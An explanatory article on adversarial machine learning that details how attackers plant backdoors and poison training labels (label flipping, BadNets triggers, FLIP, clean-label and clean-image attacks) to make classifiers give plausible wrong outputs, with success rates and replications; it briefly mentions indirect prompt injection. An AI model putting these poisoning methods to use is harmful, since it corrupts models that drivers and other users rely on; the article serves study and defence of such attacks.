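# Misleading labels in machine learning: how attackers make a model's outputs deceive its users

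## What is a misleading label, and where can an attacker create one?

A misleading label is a wrong answer that an attacker has caused a machine learning model to give, and that looks plausible to whoever relies on it. Models sort email, read X-rays, recognise road signs and grade essays. People and other programs act on the results, often without checking them, so someone who profits from a particular wrong answer has a reason to interfere. The phrase dates back to at least 2018, when Lin, Wu and Tang planted hidden behaviour in a model that recognises obstacles for self-driving cars (*Generating Misleading Labels in Machine Learning Models*). Adversarial machine learning is the wider field that covers attacks on machine learning and defences against them.

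### How a model comes to give labels

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Its developers begin with a training set, e.g. thousands of photographs of road signs, each with a label attached such as "stop" or "speed limit 50". The model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its parameters or weights. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, an early paper on tampering with neural networks, write the goal of training as

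$$\Theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\big(F_{\Theta}(x_i),\, z_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a training input, $z_i$ is its label, $F_\Theta$ is the model with weights $\Theta$, and $\mathcal{L}$ is a loss function, which grows as the model's prediction moves away from the label. The training program runs through the examples many times and adjusts the weights a little at each step to reduce the total loss. The formula contains labels but no term for the truth, so if someone has labelled a stop sign "speed limit 50", training adjusts the weights to predict "speed limit 50" for that picture, just as it would for a correct label.

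Once trained, the model takes a new photograph and returns a probability for each class, such as 0.94 for "stop", 0.04 for "give way" and 0.02 for everything else. This full list of probabilities is a soft label. The class with the highest probability becomes the label, and users commonly read the 0.94 as a confidence score. A high score means that the picture resembles what the model learned to associate with that class. The label can still be wrong, and a tampered model can return a wrong label with a very high score.

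Before release, developers measure a model's accuracy on a test set, labelled examples kept out of training. In *SoK*, a 2018 survey of security and privacy in machine learning, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues stress that the training and test sets must not overlap, because the purpose is to measure how the model performs on inputs it was not trained on.

Labels can take forms other than class names. When the task is to find objects in a picture, each label contains both a class and a box. *CIS-BA* (Zhao, Lang and colleagues, 2025) writes the label as five numbers: the class, then the horizontal and vertical positions of the box's top-left and bottom-right corners. The box gives an attacker more ways to cause an error. *AutoDetect* (2025), a paper on military object detection, lists four errors: the wrong class, the wrong location, too many detections and no detection. An essay grade is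 a numerical label. For a language model that answers questions, the label is a piece of text. In training, it is the reply that the developers attached to a question for the model to imitate.

### Errors that nobody intended

Most wrong labels are not caused by an attacker. Annotators get tired, misread blurred pictures or disagree about borderline cases, which causes unintentional label noise in the training set. Even with perfect training labels, models make mistakes. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), excludes flaws such as plain inaccuracy from the field.

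Road vehicles show why it matters to distinguish attacks from other causes of error. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, treat rain, fog, poor light and partly hidden objects as environmental conditions, which can amplify or mask an attack but are not attacks themselves. Nor do they count two slower processes as attacks, though both can look like deliberate corruption of the model. These are concept drift, in which the world gradually stops resembling the training data, and model decay, in which performance falls even though the data have not changed. They also recall two well-known crashes that involved no attacker, a fatal one in Florida involving a Tesla on Autopilot and one in Tempe, Arizona, where a self-driving Uber hit a pedestrian.

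It is therefore hard to tell from a single wrong label whether an attacker caused it. An attacker chooses which examples or inputs are mislabeled, and usually which wrong label they get, whereas honest errors occur where the pictures are hard to label or the annotators are careless. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs either a pattern across many labels or a record of how the labels, the data and the model were produced.

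### Five places to interfere with a road camera

Some cars have a camera behind the windscreen that labels road objects. Papernot and colleagues trace the steps in such a system, from a physical sign to a picture file, an array of numbers, a set of class probabilities, and finally a signal to the brakes. Gupta and Passerone group the places an attacker can interfere into data, models and inputs. A finer division is useful because labels often come from a different supplier than the pictures, and many systems look up stored material while they run.

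| Point of attack | Who could act there | What they must know or control | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label source | An annotator, a labelling contractor, or whoever runs an automatic labelling program | The label files | The carmaker that bought the labels, and road users near its cars |
| Training data | A contributor to a public dataset, or someone who alters objects that will be photographed | Where the developer gets its pictures | Every developer who trains on the data, and their customers |
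| Model file | A hired training service, or someone who uploads a ready-made model | The weights, and usually the whole training process | Everyone who installs the file |
| Input | A passer-by with a printed sticker or a lamp | A line of sight to the camera, and some idea of how similar models respond | People in and around the cars that pass that spot |
| Retrieved material | Someone who can edit a map, a database or a web page | Which sources the system consults | Every user whose system fetches the altered entry |

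Data poisoning means changing training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. An attacker can do this by interfering with the label source, the training data or both. If the attacker changes only the labels and leaves the pictures alone, it is called label flipping. Zhao and colleagues assume an attacker who can change only labels, because the victim outsources annotation but checks the pictures for tampering and trains the model in-house. They altered labels in 1,779 of the 118,287 training images of MS-COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, without changing the images. For example, they labeled a person under an umbrella as a "stop sign".

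An attacker who can alter the pictures does not need to change the labels. A clean-label attack is poisoning in which every altered example keeps a label that a human would call correct. *Checkerboard* (2026) describes a typical setting, in which a developer gathers data from several outside sources and the attacker controls some of the samples but has no control over the training. The attacker may not even need a computer. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on defences, gives the example of someone who puts stickers on real stop signs in the hope that a data-collection car will photograph them. Looking through the pictures is a weak safeguard. *Securing Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that the changes in its poisoned sign images are barely visible and that inspecting every image by hand is not feasible.

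Whoever supplies the model file has the most power. Gu and colleagues describe a user who sends a model design and training data to an outside trainer and gets back finished weights. The trainer can add examples, change the training settings or write the weights by hand. The user may instead download a ready-made model from a public repository and adapt it. Either way, the file can contain a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular sticker on a sign. The target label is the wrong label the attacker wants the model to give.

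Anyone on the pavement can alter the input by changing a road sign, and the change works on the next car that passes, without a developer having to photograph the sign and train on the picture. Gupta and Passerone rate the skill needed to attack a camera as low, since a printed patch may be enough. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that an untampered model mislabels it.

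Cars also rely on stored material. Gupta and Passerone list detailed digital maps among the components of Baidu's and Mercedes-Benz's automated driving systems, so a false speed limit in a map could in principle be shown to the driver as though the car had read it off a sign. Many language models fetch documents or web pages before answering, and Vassilev and colleagues classify instructions hidden in such material as indirect prompt injection.

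How hard each of these is depends on the victim's practices. Gupta and Passerone judge that poisoning is generally harder than tampering with inputs because it requires privileged access to a data or model pipeline. That seems right for a company that films its own roads and labels its own pictures. It is less convincing for developers who collect data from the public internet, because Vassilev and colleagues say an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the datasets used for training.

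### What the attacker knows

Security researchers set out such assumptions in a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In a white-box attack, as Vassilev and colleagues define it, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the model's design and its training settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between. For example, the attacker might know the design but not the weights. Papers use these terms differently, so each paper's definition is worth checking. Papernot and colleagues, for instance, call an attack white-box even if the attacker has only some information about the model or its training data.

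White-box experiments show the worst that could happen, while black-box experiments are closer to what an outsider could do. Their results can differ greatly. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published sticker attacks on four commercial car models whose software is secret. They designed the stickers on publicly available machine-learning models, hoping the stickers would also work on the cars. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack method, 28 failed completely. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. Yet the attacks worked every time against certain functions of certain cars, so the low average understates the risk to the owners of those cars.

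An attacker can also control much of a model's training data while knowing little about the model. *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud* (2026) studies an attacker who adds samples to public collections of laser scans of roads. The attacker supplies up to 40% of the training data but doesn't know the victim's model design, loss function or training settings.

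### The attacker's problem, stated formally

Two measurements describe how well an attack works. Clean accuracy is the share of untampered test inputs that the model labels correctly. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that produce the output the attacker wants. For backdoors, *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) defines this rate as the share of trigger-containing test inputs that the model assigns to the target label.

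Write $S$ for the inputs the attacker cares about, $t(x)$ for the wrong output they want on input $x$, $f$ for the system in its normal state, and $f_a$ for the system after the attacker has made some change $a$ that their access allows. The attacker's problem is then

$$\max_{a}\ \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \mathbf{1}\big[f_a(x) = t(x)\big]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CA}(f) - \mathrm{CA}(f_a) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad f_a(x)\ \text{looks plausible for every } x \in S$$

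The attacker maximises the attack success rate, where the bracket is 1 when the attacker gets the desired output and 0 otherwise. CA is clean accuracy, and $\varepsilon$ is a margin, perhaps half a percentage point, small enough that nobody would suspect anything. Gu and colleagues instead require the model to reach a fixed accuracy $a^{*}$ on the user's own validation data, which the attacker cannot see. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) keeps the same two aims, high success on triggered inputs and preserved performance on clean ones.

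The plausibility condition concerns whether the person or program receiving the label would believe it. A driver who sees "80" on the dashboard after passing a 30 km/h sign may believe it, because 80 is an ordinary speed limit, but "giraffe" would be an obvious error. *Checkerboard* also has a stealth condition, but it applies to the poisoned training pictures, which must still appear to match their labels. An attack can meet either condition without meeting the other.

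An attacker who changes only the input automatically meets the accuracy condition, since the model stays the same. The attacker in *Assessing the Operational Impact of Poisoning Attacks over Augmented 3D Point Cloud* deliberately violates it to push the model towards random guessing. Vassilev and colleagues note that this kind of damage usually shows up in ordinary performance figures.

Success rates also depend on what counts as one attempt. Wang and colleagues found that commercial cars commonly keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it, so a sticker meant to hide the sign must work every time the camera might detect it. If the sticker works 90% of the time and the camera has 20 independent chances, the sign stays hidden in only about 12% of approaches ($0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$). When Wang and colleagues accounted for this memory, some attacks that had success rates of 50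 to 90% when measured as in published work dropped to 6.6% or less.

### Why average accuracy hides the attack

Suppose a test set holds 10,000 road pictures and an untampered model labels 9,500 of them correctly, a clean accuracy of 95%. An attacker then makes the model mislabel ten pictures that it used to get right. The attack success rate on those ten is 100%, but overall accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage point, to 94.9%. Chance alone produces larger differences. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the standard error of accuracy on 10,000 random pictures is $\sqrt{0.95 \times 0.05 / 10{,}000}$, or about 0.22 percentage points.

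That example makes the test look more effective than it is, because it assumes that the test includes the targeted pictures. With a backdoor it normally doesn't, since the user does not know the trigger and has no reason to photograph stop signs with that particular sticker, so accuracy may not fall at all. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in an earlier version of their survey *SoK*, trace this weakness to the fact that accuracy measures expected error over inputs as they commonly occur. A model can score very well and still be badly wrong on rare inputs, which an attacker is free to choose.

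Measuring accuracy separately for each class helps reveal attacks that make the model fail on a whole class. If 300 of the 10,000 pictures show stop signs and the model misses all of them, overall accuracy drops by up to three points, but accuracy on stop signs drops to zero. *AutoDetect* similarly notes that thorough testing would expose a detector that fails on a whole class without any trigger. An attack is much easier to overlook if the model misses only ten of the 300 stop signs. The user can measure clean accuracy at any time, but to measure the attack success rate they would have to know which inputs the attacker chose.

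## How can changing only the training labels change what a model says?

A nearest-neighbour classifier is the easiest model to attack through its labels, because its output comes directly from them. It stores the training set, and when it receives a new picture, it finds the five most similar stored pictures and returns their most common label. Suppose it stores 50,000 labelled pictures, and an attacker wants it to label a particular photograph of a truck "deer". The photograph's five nearest neighbours are all labelled "truck". If the attacker changes three of those labels to "deer", which is 0.006% of the training set, the model returns "deer". Few other pictures have the same three neighbours, so clean accuracy barely changes.

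This works only because the attacker knew which three labels to change. If someone changed three random labels to "deer", the chance that all three would be among those five neighbours would be about one in two trillion. To have an even chance of changing at least three of the five by luck, they would have to relabel 25,000 pictures, half the training set.

In most models, training combines all the labels into one set of weights rather than storing examples to look up, so a single label has a small influence on many answers. An attacker must therefore predict how the altered labels will change the trained model, and much of the research on label flipping concerns that prediction.

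### Random flips and chosen flips

Early work dealt with support vector machines, which separate two classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011), in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, showed that an attacker who controls some of the training data can subvert these models. As a remedy, they proposed correcting the table of similarities between examples that the model uses to compute its boundary.

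In *Adversarial Label Flips Attack on Support Vector Machines*, Xiao, Xiao and Eckert (2012) measured how a model's error rate depends on which training labels are flipped. They trained a support vector machine on 100 artificial points, flipped 20 labels chosen in different ways, and tested the result on 800 new points. The error rate was 1.8% with correct labels and 1.9% with 20 random flips. Flipping the points nearest the boundary, where a careless annotator would go wrong, raised it to 6.9%, and flipping the points farthest away raised it to 9.5%. When their algorithm chose the 20 labels, the error rate reached 21.8%.

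The next tests used ten real data sets with 200 training examples each. On many of them, flipping 20 chosen labels raised the error of a more flexible kind of support vector machine to 50%, no better than tossing a coin. The corrected machine from 2011 tolerated random wrong labels, but chosen ones still badly reduced its accuracy. A model's tolerance of honest annotation mistakes is therefore poor evidence that it would tolerate an attack.

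Neural networks will fit even wrong labels. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced all the training labels with random ones. The networks still reached zero error on the training set, but what they learned was useless on new data.

### Choosing labels before the victim trains

In the notation used earlier for training, let $z_i$ be the correct label of picture $x_i$ and $\tilde z_i$ the label that the attacker supplies. The attacker's problem has two levels, one inside the other:

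$$\max_{\tilde z}\ H(\Theta_{\tilde z}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Theta_{\tilde z} = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i} \mathcal{L}\big(F_{\Theta}(x_i),\, \tilde z_i\big), \qquad \#\{i : \tilde z_i \neq z_i\} \le B$$

The inner problem is the victim's ordinary training, which produces the weights $\Theta_{\tilde z}$ from whatever labels it receives. In the outer problem, the attacker looks for the labels that maximize the resulting harm $H$ while changing no more than $B$ of them. $H$ could be the overall error rate, or the number of chosen inputs to which the model assigns the attacker's intended wrong label.

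Finding the most damaging set of labels to flip is infeasible for any realistic training set. There are more than $7 \times 10^{30}$ ways to choose 20 labels out of 300, and Xiao and colleagues abandoned an exhaustive search after a month on a 12-core workstation. Picking the most damaging label, then the next most damaging, also works poorly, because each flip changes the classifier and therefore how much damage every other flip would do. The attacker has to train a model on the flipped labels to learn their combined effect.

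Xiao and colleagues replaced the problem with an easier one. Their algorithm looks for labels that conflict strongly with the original classifier's predictions but that a retrained classifier can fit well. It alternates between fitting a boundary to the current labels and choosing better labels for that boundary, and usually settles within ten rounds. For 300 examples, this took about three seconds.

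Some label-flipping attacks assume that the attacker knows what kind of model the victim will train. *Efficient Label Contamination Attacks Against Black-Box Learning Models* (Zhao, An and colleagues, 2017) studies an attacker who doesn't know this and designs the flips against a substitute model instead. When the attacker could flip up to 30% of the labels, flips designed against a simple linear model also worked well against other models. On a data set called Skin, they reduced the accuracy of a linear support vector machine to 56% and that of a more flexible one to 58%. Flips designed against the flexible machine reduced its accuracy to 38% but left the linear one at 94%. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's model should therefore design the flips against a simple one.

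Thirty per cent is a lot of labels, though, and a user would notice such a large drop in accuracy. Zhao, An and colleagues also described an attacker who cares only about certain inputs, such as a spammer who wants particular messages to get through. A backdoor would suit that attacker better, since it leaves accuracy on ordinary inputs almost unchanged.

### Triggers that the pictures already contain

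Labels alone can create a backdoor, though for years researchers thought they could not. Usually, an attacker stamps a trigger on some training pictures and gives those pictures the target label, so that the model learns to connect the two. Someone who supplies only labels cannot add a trigger to the pictures, and without it the model seems to have no way to learn the connection. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) notes that people commonly considered outsourced labelling safe from backdoors.

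Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) got around this in *Clean-Image Backdoor* by using a trigger already in the pictures. They attacked multi-label models, which list every object in a picture instead of picking one class. Such models learn which objects tend to appear together. In an example from AI Singapore's *Clean-image Backdoor*, a plain-language account of the work, a model that has recognised a traffic light and a pedestrian in a street scene becomes more likely to report a car.

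The attacker picks a combination such as person, car and traffic light, finds the training pictures that show all three, and deletes "traffic light" from their labels. The trained model then tends to leave out the traffic light in pictures that show all three. The attacker can instead add labels to make the model report a truck that isn't there, or swap labels to make it label a car as a truck.

On MS-COCO, the collection of everyday photographs, this meant altering the labels of about 1.5% of the pictures. Chen and colleagues tested the attack on trigger scenes that an untampered model had labelled correctly. It succeeded on 89.1% of them for one type of model and 96.1% for another, while the models' overall score (mean average precision) fell by half a point or less. However, untampered models also made many mistakes on these scenes, with the second type getting 36.6% of them wrong.

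Short combinations of trigger objects work best because a picture with only some of the objects keeps its correct labels. The longer the combination, the more of these pictures there are for the model to learn the right answer from.

The method's weakness is that its trigger is an ordinary street scene. Every busy crossing activates the backdoor, so the attacker cannot keep it inactive until it is needed, and the user's own test pictures will probably include some of these crossings. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, repeated the attack on two other photograph collections. The overall score fell by about two points, but the score for the attacked class fell by about 20, which a user would see by checking each class separately.

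### Fitting labels to a trigger that no picture contains

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) describes a harder attack, in which the attacker chooses a trigger in advance and the trigger appears nowhere in the training set. Jha, Hayase and Oh tested their method, FLIP, mainly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 tiny training pictures in ten classes. The attacker wants the model to label a truck as "deer" whenever the picture carries a faint pattern of stripes, which changes each pixel by at most 6 steps on a scale of 255.

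In FLIP, the attacker first trains several "expert" models that the victim never sees. The attacker gives them an ordinary backdoor by training them on truck pictures that carry the stripes and the label "deer". The attacker saves the experts' weights repeatedly during training to record how the weights change as a model acquires the backdoor.

Next, the attacker looks for labels that would push a model along the same path using clean pictures only. At this stage they are soft labels, so a truck can be, say, 70% "truck" and 30% "deer", and a program can adjust them gradually. Starting from an expert's saved weights $\theta_k$, the program takes two separate training steps. One uses the expert's own batch of pictures, including those with stripes, and leads to the weights $\theta_{k+1}$. The other uses the same batch with the stripes removed and the soft labels attached, and leads to $\phi_{k+1}$.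 The program then computes the matching loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{param}} = \frac{\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \phi_{k+1} \rVert^2}{\lVert \theta_{k+1} - \theta_k \rVert^2}$$

The numerator is the squared distance between the two sets of weights. It is zero if the labels alone changed the weights exactly as the striped pictures did. Dividing by the squared length of the expert's step keeps the much larger steps early in training from dominating the result. If the soft labels did not change the weights at all, $\phi_{k+1}$ would equal $\theta_k$ and the loss would be 1. The program adjusts the soft labels to reduce the loss, then repeats the process from other points on the path.

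This makes the two-level problem manageable because the program only has to work out how a label affects the next training step, not the whole training run. If every step matched perfectly, the victim's model would end up identical to the expert. In practice it drifts away from the expert, but it can still learn the backdoor.

An annotator normally has to hand in one class per picture, so the attacker finally rounds the soft labels. Each picture gets a score,

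$$s(x_i) = \max_{c \neq z_i} \tilde\ell_{i,c} - \tilde\ell_{i,z_i}$$

where $\tilde\ell_{i,c}$ is the raw value behind the soft label's probability for class $c$. The score is high when the soft label strongly favours some wrong class over the correct one. The attacker flips the pictures with the highest scores and leaves all the other labels correct.

### Results and replication

In the main experiment the victim trained a small network, ResNet-32, from scratch. The table compares FLIP with a simpler attack that relabels randomly chosen trucks as "deer".

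| Labels changed | FLIP: clean accuracy (%) | FLIP: attack success (%) | Random trucks: clean accuracy (%) | Random trucks: attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.38 | 0.1 | – | – |
| 300 | 92.09 | 54.9 | – | – |
| 500 | 91.73 | 87.2 | 91.71 | 7.7 |
| 1,000 | 90.68 | 99.4 | 90.95 | 16.2 |
| 1,500 | 89.87 | 99.8 | 90.04 | 23.0 |
| 5,000 | – | – | 82.97 | 94.9 |

Flipping 1,000 labels, or 2% of the total, made the model classify 99.4% of striped trucks as "deer", while its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell by 1.7 percentage points. Random relabelling reached a similar success rate only at 5,000 flips. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training pictures of trucks, so by then every truck was labelled "deer" and the model had no examples of the "truck" class to learn from.

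Both attacks lower accuracy by about the same amount for a given number of flips. Xu and colleagues suggest that the features the relabelled pictures share also occur in a similar proportion of ordinary test pictures, which the model then mislabels too. If so, the loss of accuracy depends mostly on the number of flips, and a clever attacker gains by needing fewer. With 500 flips, FLIP succeeded 87.2% of the time and lowered accuracy by 0.65 percentage points. Few users would investigate a drop that small, since they have no untampered model to compare with.

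Researchers only partly understand why FLIP works. When Jha and colleagues relabelled the 1,000 pictures most similar to the trigger, the success rate was just 17.9%, hardly better than chance, which suggests that FLIP does more than pick trucks that look a little striped. They also found that batches with the designed labels at first push the model's weights in almost exactly the same direction as clean batches do. After about 200 batches, the direction switches abruptly to that of the striped pictures. The attack seems to depend on the combined effect of many pictures, so looking at flipped pictures one at a time would probably not reveal the trigger.

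The type of trigger matters too. Small black-and-white patches in the four corners worked even better than stripes, succeeding 95.3% of the time after only 300 label flips. A trigger of three altered pixels succeeded just 21.2% of the time after 1,000 flips.

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, repeated the experiment with 1,500 flips, using the labels that Jha and colleagues had released. They got 99.73% for the stripes over three training runs, against a published 99.8%, but only 32.4% for the corner patches, against a published 99.9%. Clean accuracy matched almost exactly, so the training was sound. However, Dey and Islam put a patch in one corner instead of all four, so the corner-patch results aren't directly comparable, as they acknowledge. Their result doesn't refute the original figure, but it suggests that the backdoor may work poorly when its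 trigger is incomplete.

New label sets for three other pairs of classes also worked, with success rates between 94.4% and 99.4%, so the result was not specific to trucks and deer. Similar classes inflate these rates slightly, because even a model trained on correct labels classifies 6.1% of striped dogs as cats.

Dey and Islam found that 1,297 of the 1,500 original flips were on pictures of trucks, and that 1,209 of the 1,500 carried the label "deer". The method does not require the flips to be this concentrated, and roughly one in seven was on a picture from another class. An investigator who looked only for trucks labelled "deer" would miss a good part of the tampering.

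### Passing a backdoor through distillation

In distillation, a user trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Often the teacher is a large model that someone else has published, and the student is a smaller one that is cheaper to run. The user runs the teacher on their own pictures and trains the student on the soft labels it produces.

An ordinary backdoor does not survive distillation. The teacher gives wrong labels only for pictures with the trigger, and the user's pictures don't contain it, so the student receives only normal labels. Jha and colleagues confirmed this with a teacher that mislabelled 99.9% of triggered pictures, whose student mislabelled 0.2% of them. Researchers had therefore recommended distillation as a way to clean a suspicious model.

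The protection disappears if the attacker designs the labels for the purpose. A variant called softFLIP keeps the soft labels and skips the rounding. To make them less conspicuous, the attacker blends each one with the truth:

$$\text{final label} = \alpha \times \text{true label} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{designed soft label}$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$, a ResNet-18 student labelled 93.67% of clean pictures correctly and gave the target label for 86.1% of triggered ones. At that setting, the true class holds at least 80% of the probability in every label. A user who checked only the top class of each label would find no mistakes, because the backdoor is entirely in the remaining 20%. At $\alpha = 0.9$, the attack's success rate dropped to 33.6%.

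These experiments gave the designed labels directly to the student. An attacker who runs the teacher as an online service could do the same if they had already worked out labels for the user's pictures. An attacker who publishes the teacher as a file would also have to train it to produce those labels.

### How much the attacker must know

The table above applies to an attacker who has all of the victim's pictures and knows which network the victim will train. Jha and colleagues estimate that a basic version of the attack needs little computing power, less than an hour on one graphics processor.

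The attacker's access to the pictures matters most. With 1,500 flipped labels, FLIP succeeded 98.5% of the time when the attacker had 80% of the pictures, 74.1% with 40%, and 21.8% with 20%. A contractor who labels an entire collection has enough access, but a single crowd worker who sees a few hundred pictures does not, although a group of workers acting together might.

Sources disagree about how much the attacker must know about the model. Jha and colleagues call FLIP robust to a change of architecture. Labels designed on ResNet-32 still had a 98% success rate on the related ResNet-18 with 1,500 flips. On VGG-19, an older and much larger design, their success rate was 63%, and even labels made for VGG-19 reached only 69.5%. When the victim adjusted only the last layer of a large pre-trained network, a common way to build a classifier, the success rate fell to 40.2%. Xu and colleagues found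 FLIP highly sensitive to the victim's architecture and say it fails on more complex datasets, including one of traffic signs.

Part of the disagreement comes from the number of flips. Xu and colleagues normally changed 1% of the labels, which is 500 on CIFAR-10. At 500 flips, the figure in the original paper is 87.2% when attacker and victim both use ResNet-32, but 23.1% when the victim uses VGG-19 and 14.5% when the victim adjusts only the last layer of a pre-trained network. Xu and colleagues also set a different goal, requiring the trigger to work on pictures of every class. FLIP looks dangerous when the attacker knows a lot and can change 2 or 3% of the labels, and unreliable otherwise.

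Xu and colleagues then removed much of the need for this knowledge by letting the attacker choose the trigger. Their program searches the pictures for a visual feature that some already have and that is unrelated to their class, such as a certain background colour. The attacker gives the target label to the pictures where the feature is strongest. A few labels are enough because the feature is easy to learn. An attacker who could see only 10% of the training pictures succeeded 90.3% of the time on CIFAR-10 and lowered clean accuracy by 0.15 points. With the same access, FLIP succeeded 20.4% of the time. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the success rates were 68.2% for Xu and colleagues' attack and 1.3% for FLIP.

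The new method has its own drawback. To use the backdoor, the attacker needs a second program to redraw each picture so that it shows the feature, so the attacker must be able to alter the digital file before the model receives it. This is easy for someone uploading pictures to a website, but much harder for someone using a sticker at the roadside.

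## How does a hidden trigger make a model mislabel only chosen inputs?

An attacker who can alter training pictures as well as labels can choose almost any trigger. The standard method, which adds copies of some training pictures with the same small mark and the target label, dates from 2017, when Gu and colleagues introduced BadNets. Training then minimises

$$\sum_{(x,z)\,\in\,\text{clean}} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(x),\, z\big) \;+ \sum_{x\,\in\,\text{poisoned}} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\Theta(T(x)),\, t\big)$$

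Here $T(x)$ is the picture $x$ with the trigger added, and $t$ is the target label. The first sum covers the ordinary task, and the second shrinks as the model learns to output $t$ whenever the trigger is present. The poisoned pictures may have little else in common, so reacting to the trigger is the easiest way to match their labels. This shortcut barely interferes with the ordinary task because clean pictures do not contain the trigger.

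### Learning the task and the shortcut

Gu and colleagues tested whether a single ordinary network could both do its task and mislabel inputs containing a trigger. A second network could detect the trigger and override the first, but an attacker usually can't add one because the user specifies the network's design. They first tested the attack on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. They ran it 90 times, once for every combination of a true digit and a wrong one. The models gave the intended wrong answer for at least 99.91% of digits with the trigger, while the error rate on digits without it rose by at most 0.17 percentage points and in some cases fell.

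Ordinary testing misses this backdoor for the reason given earlier: none of the user's own digits has a bright pixel in that corner.

Gu and colleagues then tested the attack on US road signs, using a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower as the trigger, each about the size of a Post-it note. The three models labelled between 90.3% and 94.2% of marked stop signs as speed limits. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for a model trained without the attack. However, the bomb model's accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs was 76.3%, compared with 88.3% for the unattacked model, and a user who checked each class separately might have noticed the drop.

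The researchers also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model labelled the photograph as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a physical trigger can work, but one photograph is not enough to measure how reliably it works.

Part of the backdoor survived when a user adapted the model to a new task. Gu and colleagues took a tampered model trained on US signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs. The new model labelled 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. When they started from an untampered model, the trigger reduced accuracy only from 72.7% to 70.2%. The attacker could strengthen the effect by multiplying the weights that feed the trigger-detecting neurons by 20 before releasing the model. Accuracy then dropped to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and 68.3% on clean signs.

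### A backdoor that changes an obstacle's size

A trigger can also corrupt a model's measurement of an object's size. In 2018 Lin and colleagues attacked the part of a self-driving system that recognises obstacles. It used Mask R-CNN, a network that returns a class, a box and a mask (the pixels the object covers) for each object it finds. They poisoned the training data, and the resulting network clearly changed the size of the box and mask around objects that carried the trigger. Accuracy on objects without the trigger fell slightly, by an amount they judged imperceptible to users.

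For a car, a bounding box of the wrong size can be as dangerous as the wrong class label. Software that plans a route around the box may steer too close to the real obstacle, and software that estimates distance from the box's size will get the distance wrong.

Lin and colleagues also looked for the backdoor inside the network by displaying its weight matrices as pictures and modifying the weights, but it remained well hidden. They concluded that users would find it hard to detect or filter out.

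Gu and colleagues had more success, but they knew the trigger. In the digit model, they could see filters in the first layer that responded to the trigger. They found no such filters in the road-sign model, where signs and stickers appear at many sizes and angles. But they compared that network's average activity on pictures with and without the sticker, and found three groups of neurons in a later layer that became active only when the sticker was present. A user who doesn't know the trigger cannot make that comparison. The failed search by Lin and colleagues is weak evidence about methods that try to reconstruct an unknown trigger, but it does suggest that inspecting the weights by eye is not enough.

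### Poisoned pictures with correct labels

Defenders can look for BadNets poisoning in the training set, because most of the poisoned pictures have obviously wrong labels. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) measured how easy these pictures are to find. They hid 100 of them among the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, trained a separate classifier on 1,024 clean pictures, and ranked the training set by how poorly each label matched that classifier's predictions. The 300 most suspicious pictures included about 20 of the poisoned ones, whereas 300 pictures chosen at random would include fewer than one on average.

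A clean-label attack avoids this evidence. If the target label is "bird", the attacker adds the trigger only to real birds and leaves their labels alone. On its own, this hardly works. Turner and colleagues put the trigger on a quarter of the target class, or 1,250 pictures, and the success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes. The model can already recognise a bird from its wings and beak, so the loss on these pictures soon becomes small and further training does little to make the model rely on the trigger.

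Turner and colleagues therefore made the birds harder to recognise before adding the trigger. One way was to use an image-generating network to blend each picture slightly towards another class. A more effective way was to turn each one into an adversarial example for a separate model $F$ that the attacker had already trained:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\lVert x' - x\rVert \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(F(x'),\, z\big)$$

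This finds the altered picture $x'$ that maximizes $F$'s loss on the correct label $z$, while $\varepsilon$ keeps the change small enough that a person still sees a bird. Because the change disrupts the usual features, the trigger becomes the more dependable clue. When Turner and colleagues removed the trigger from the poisoned pictures, the victim model's loss on them stayed high throughout training, which confirms that the model was relying on the trigger.

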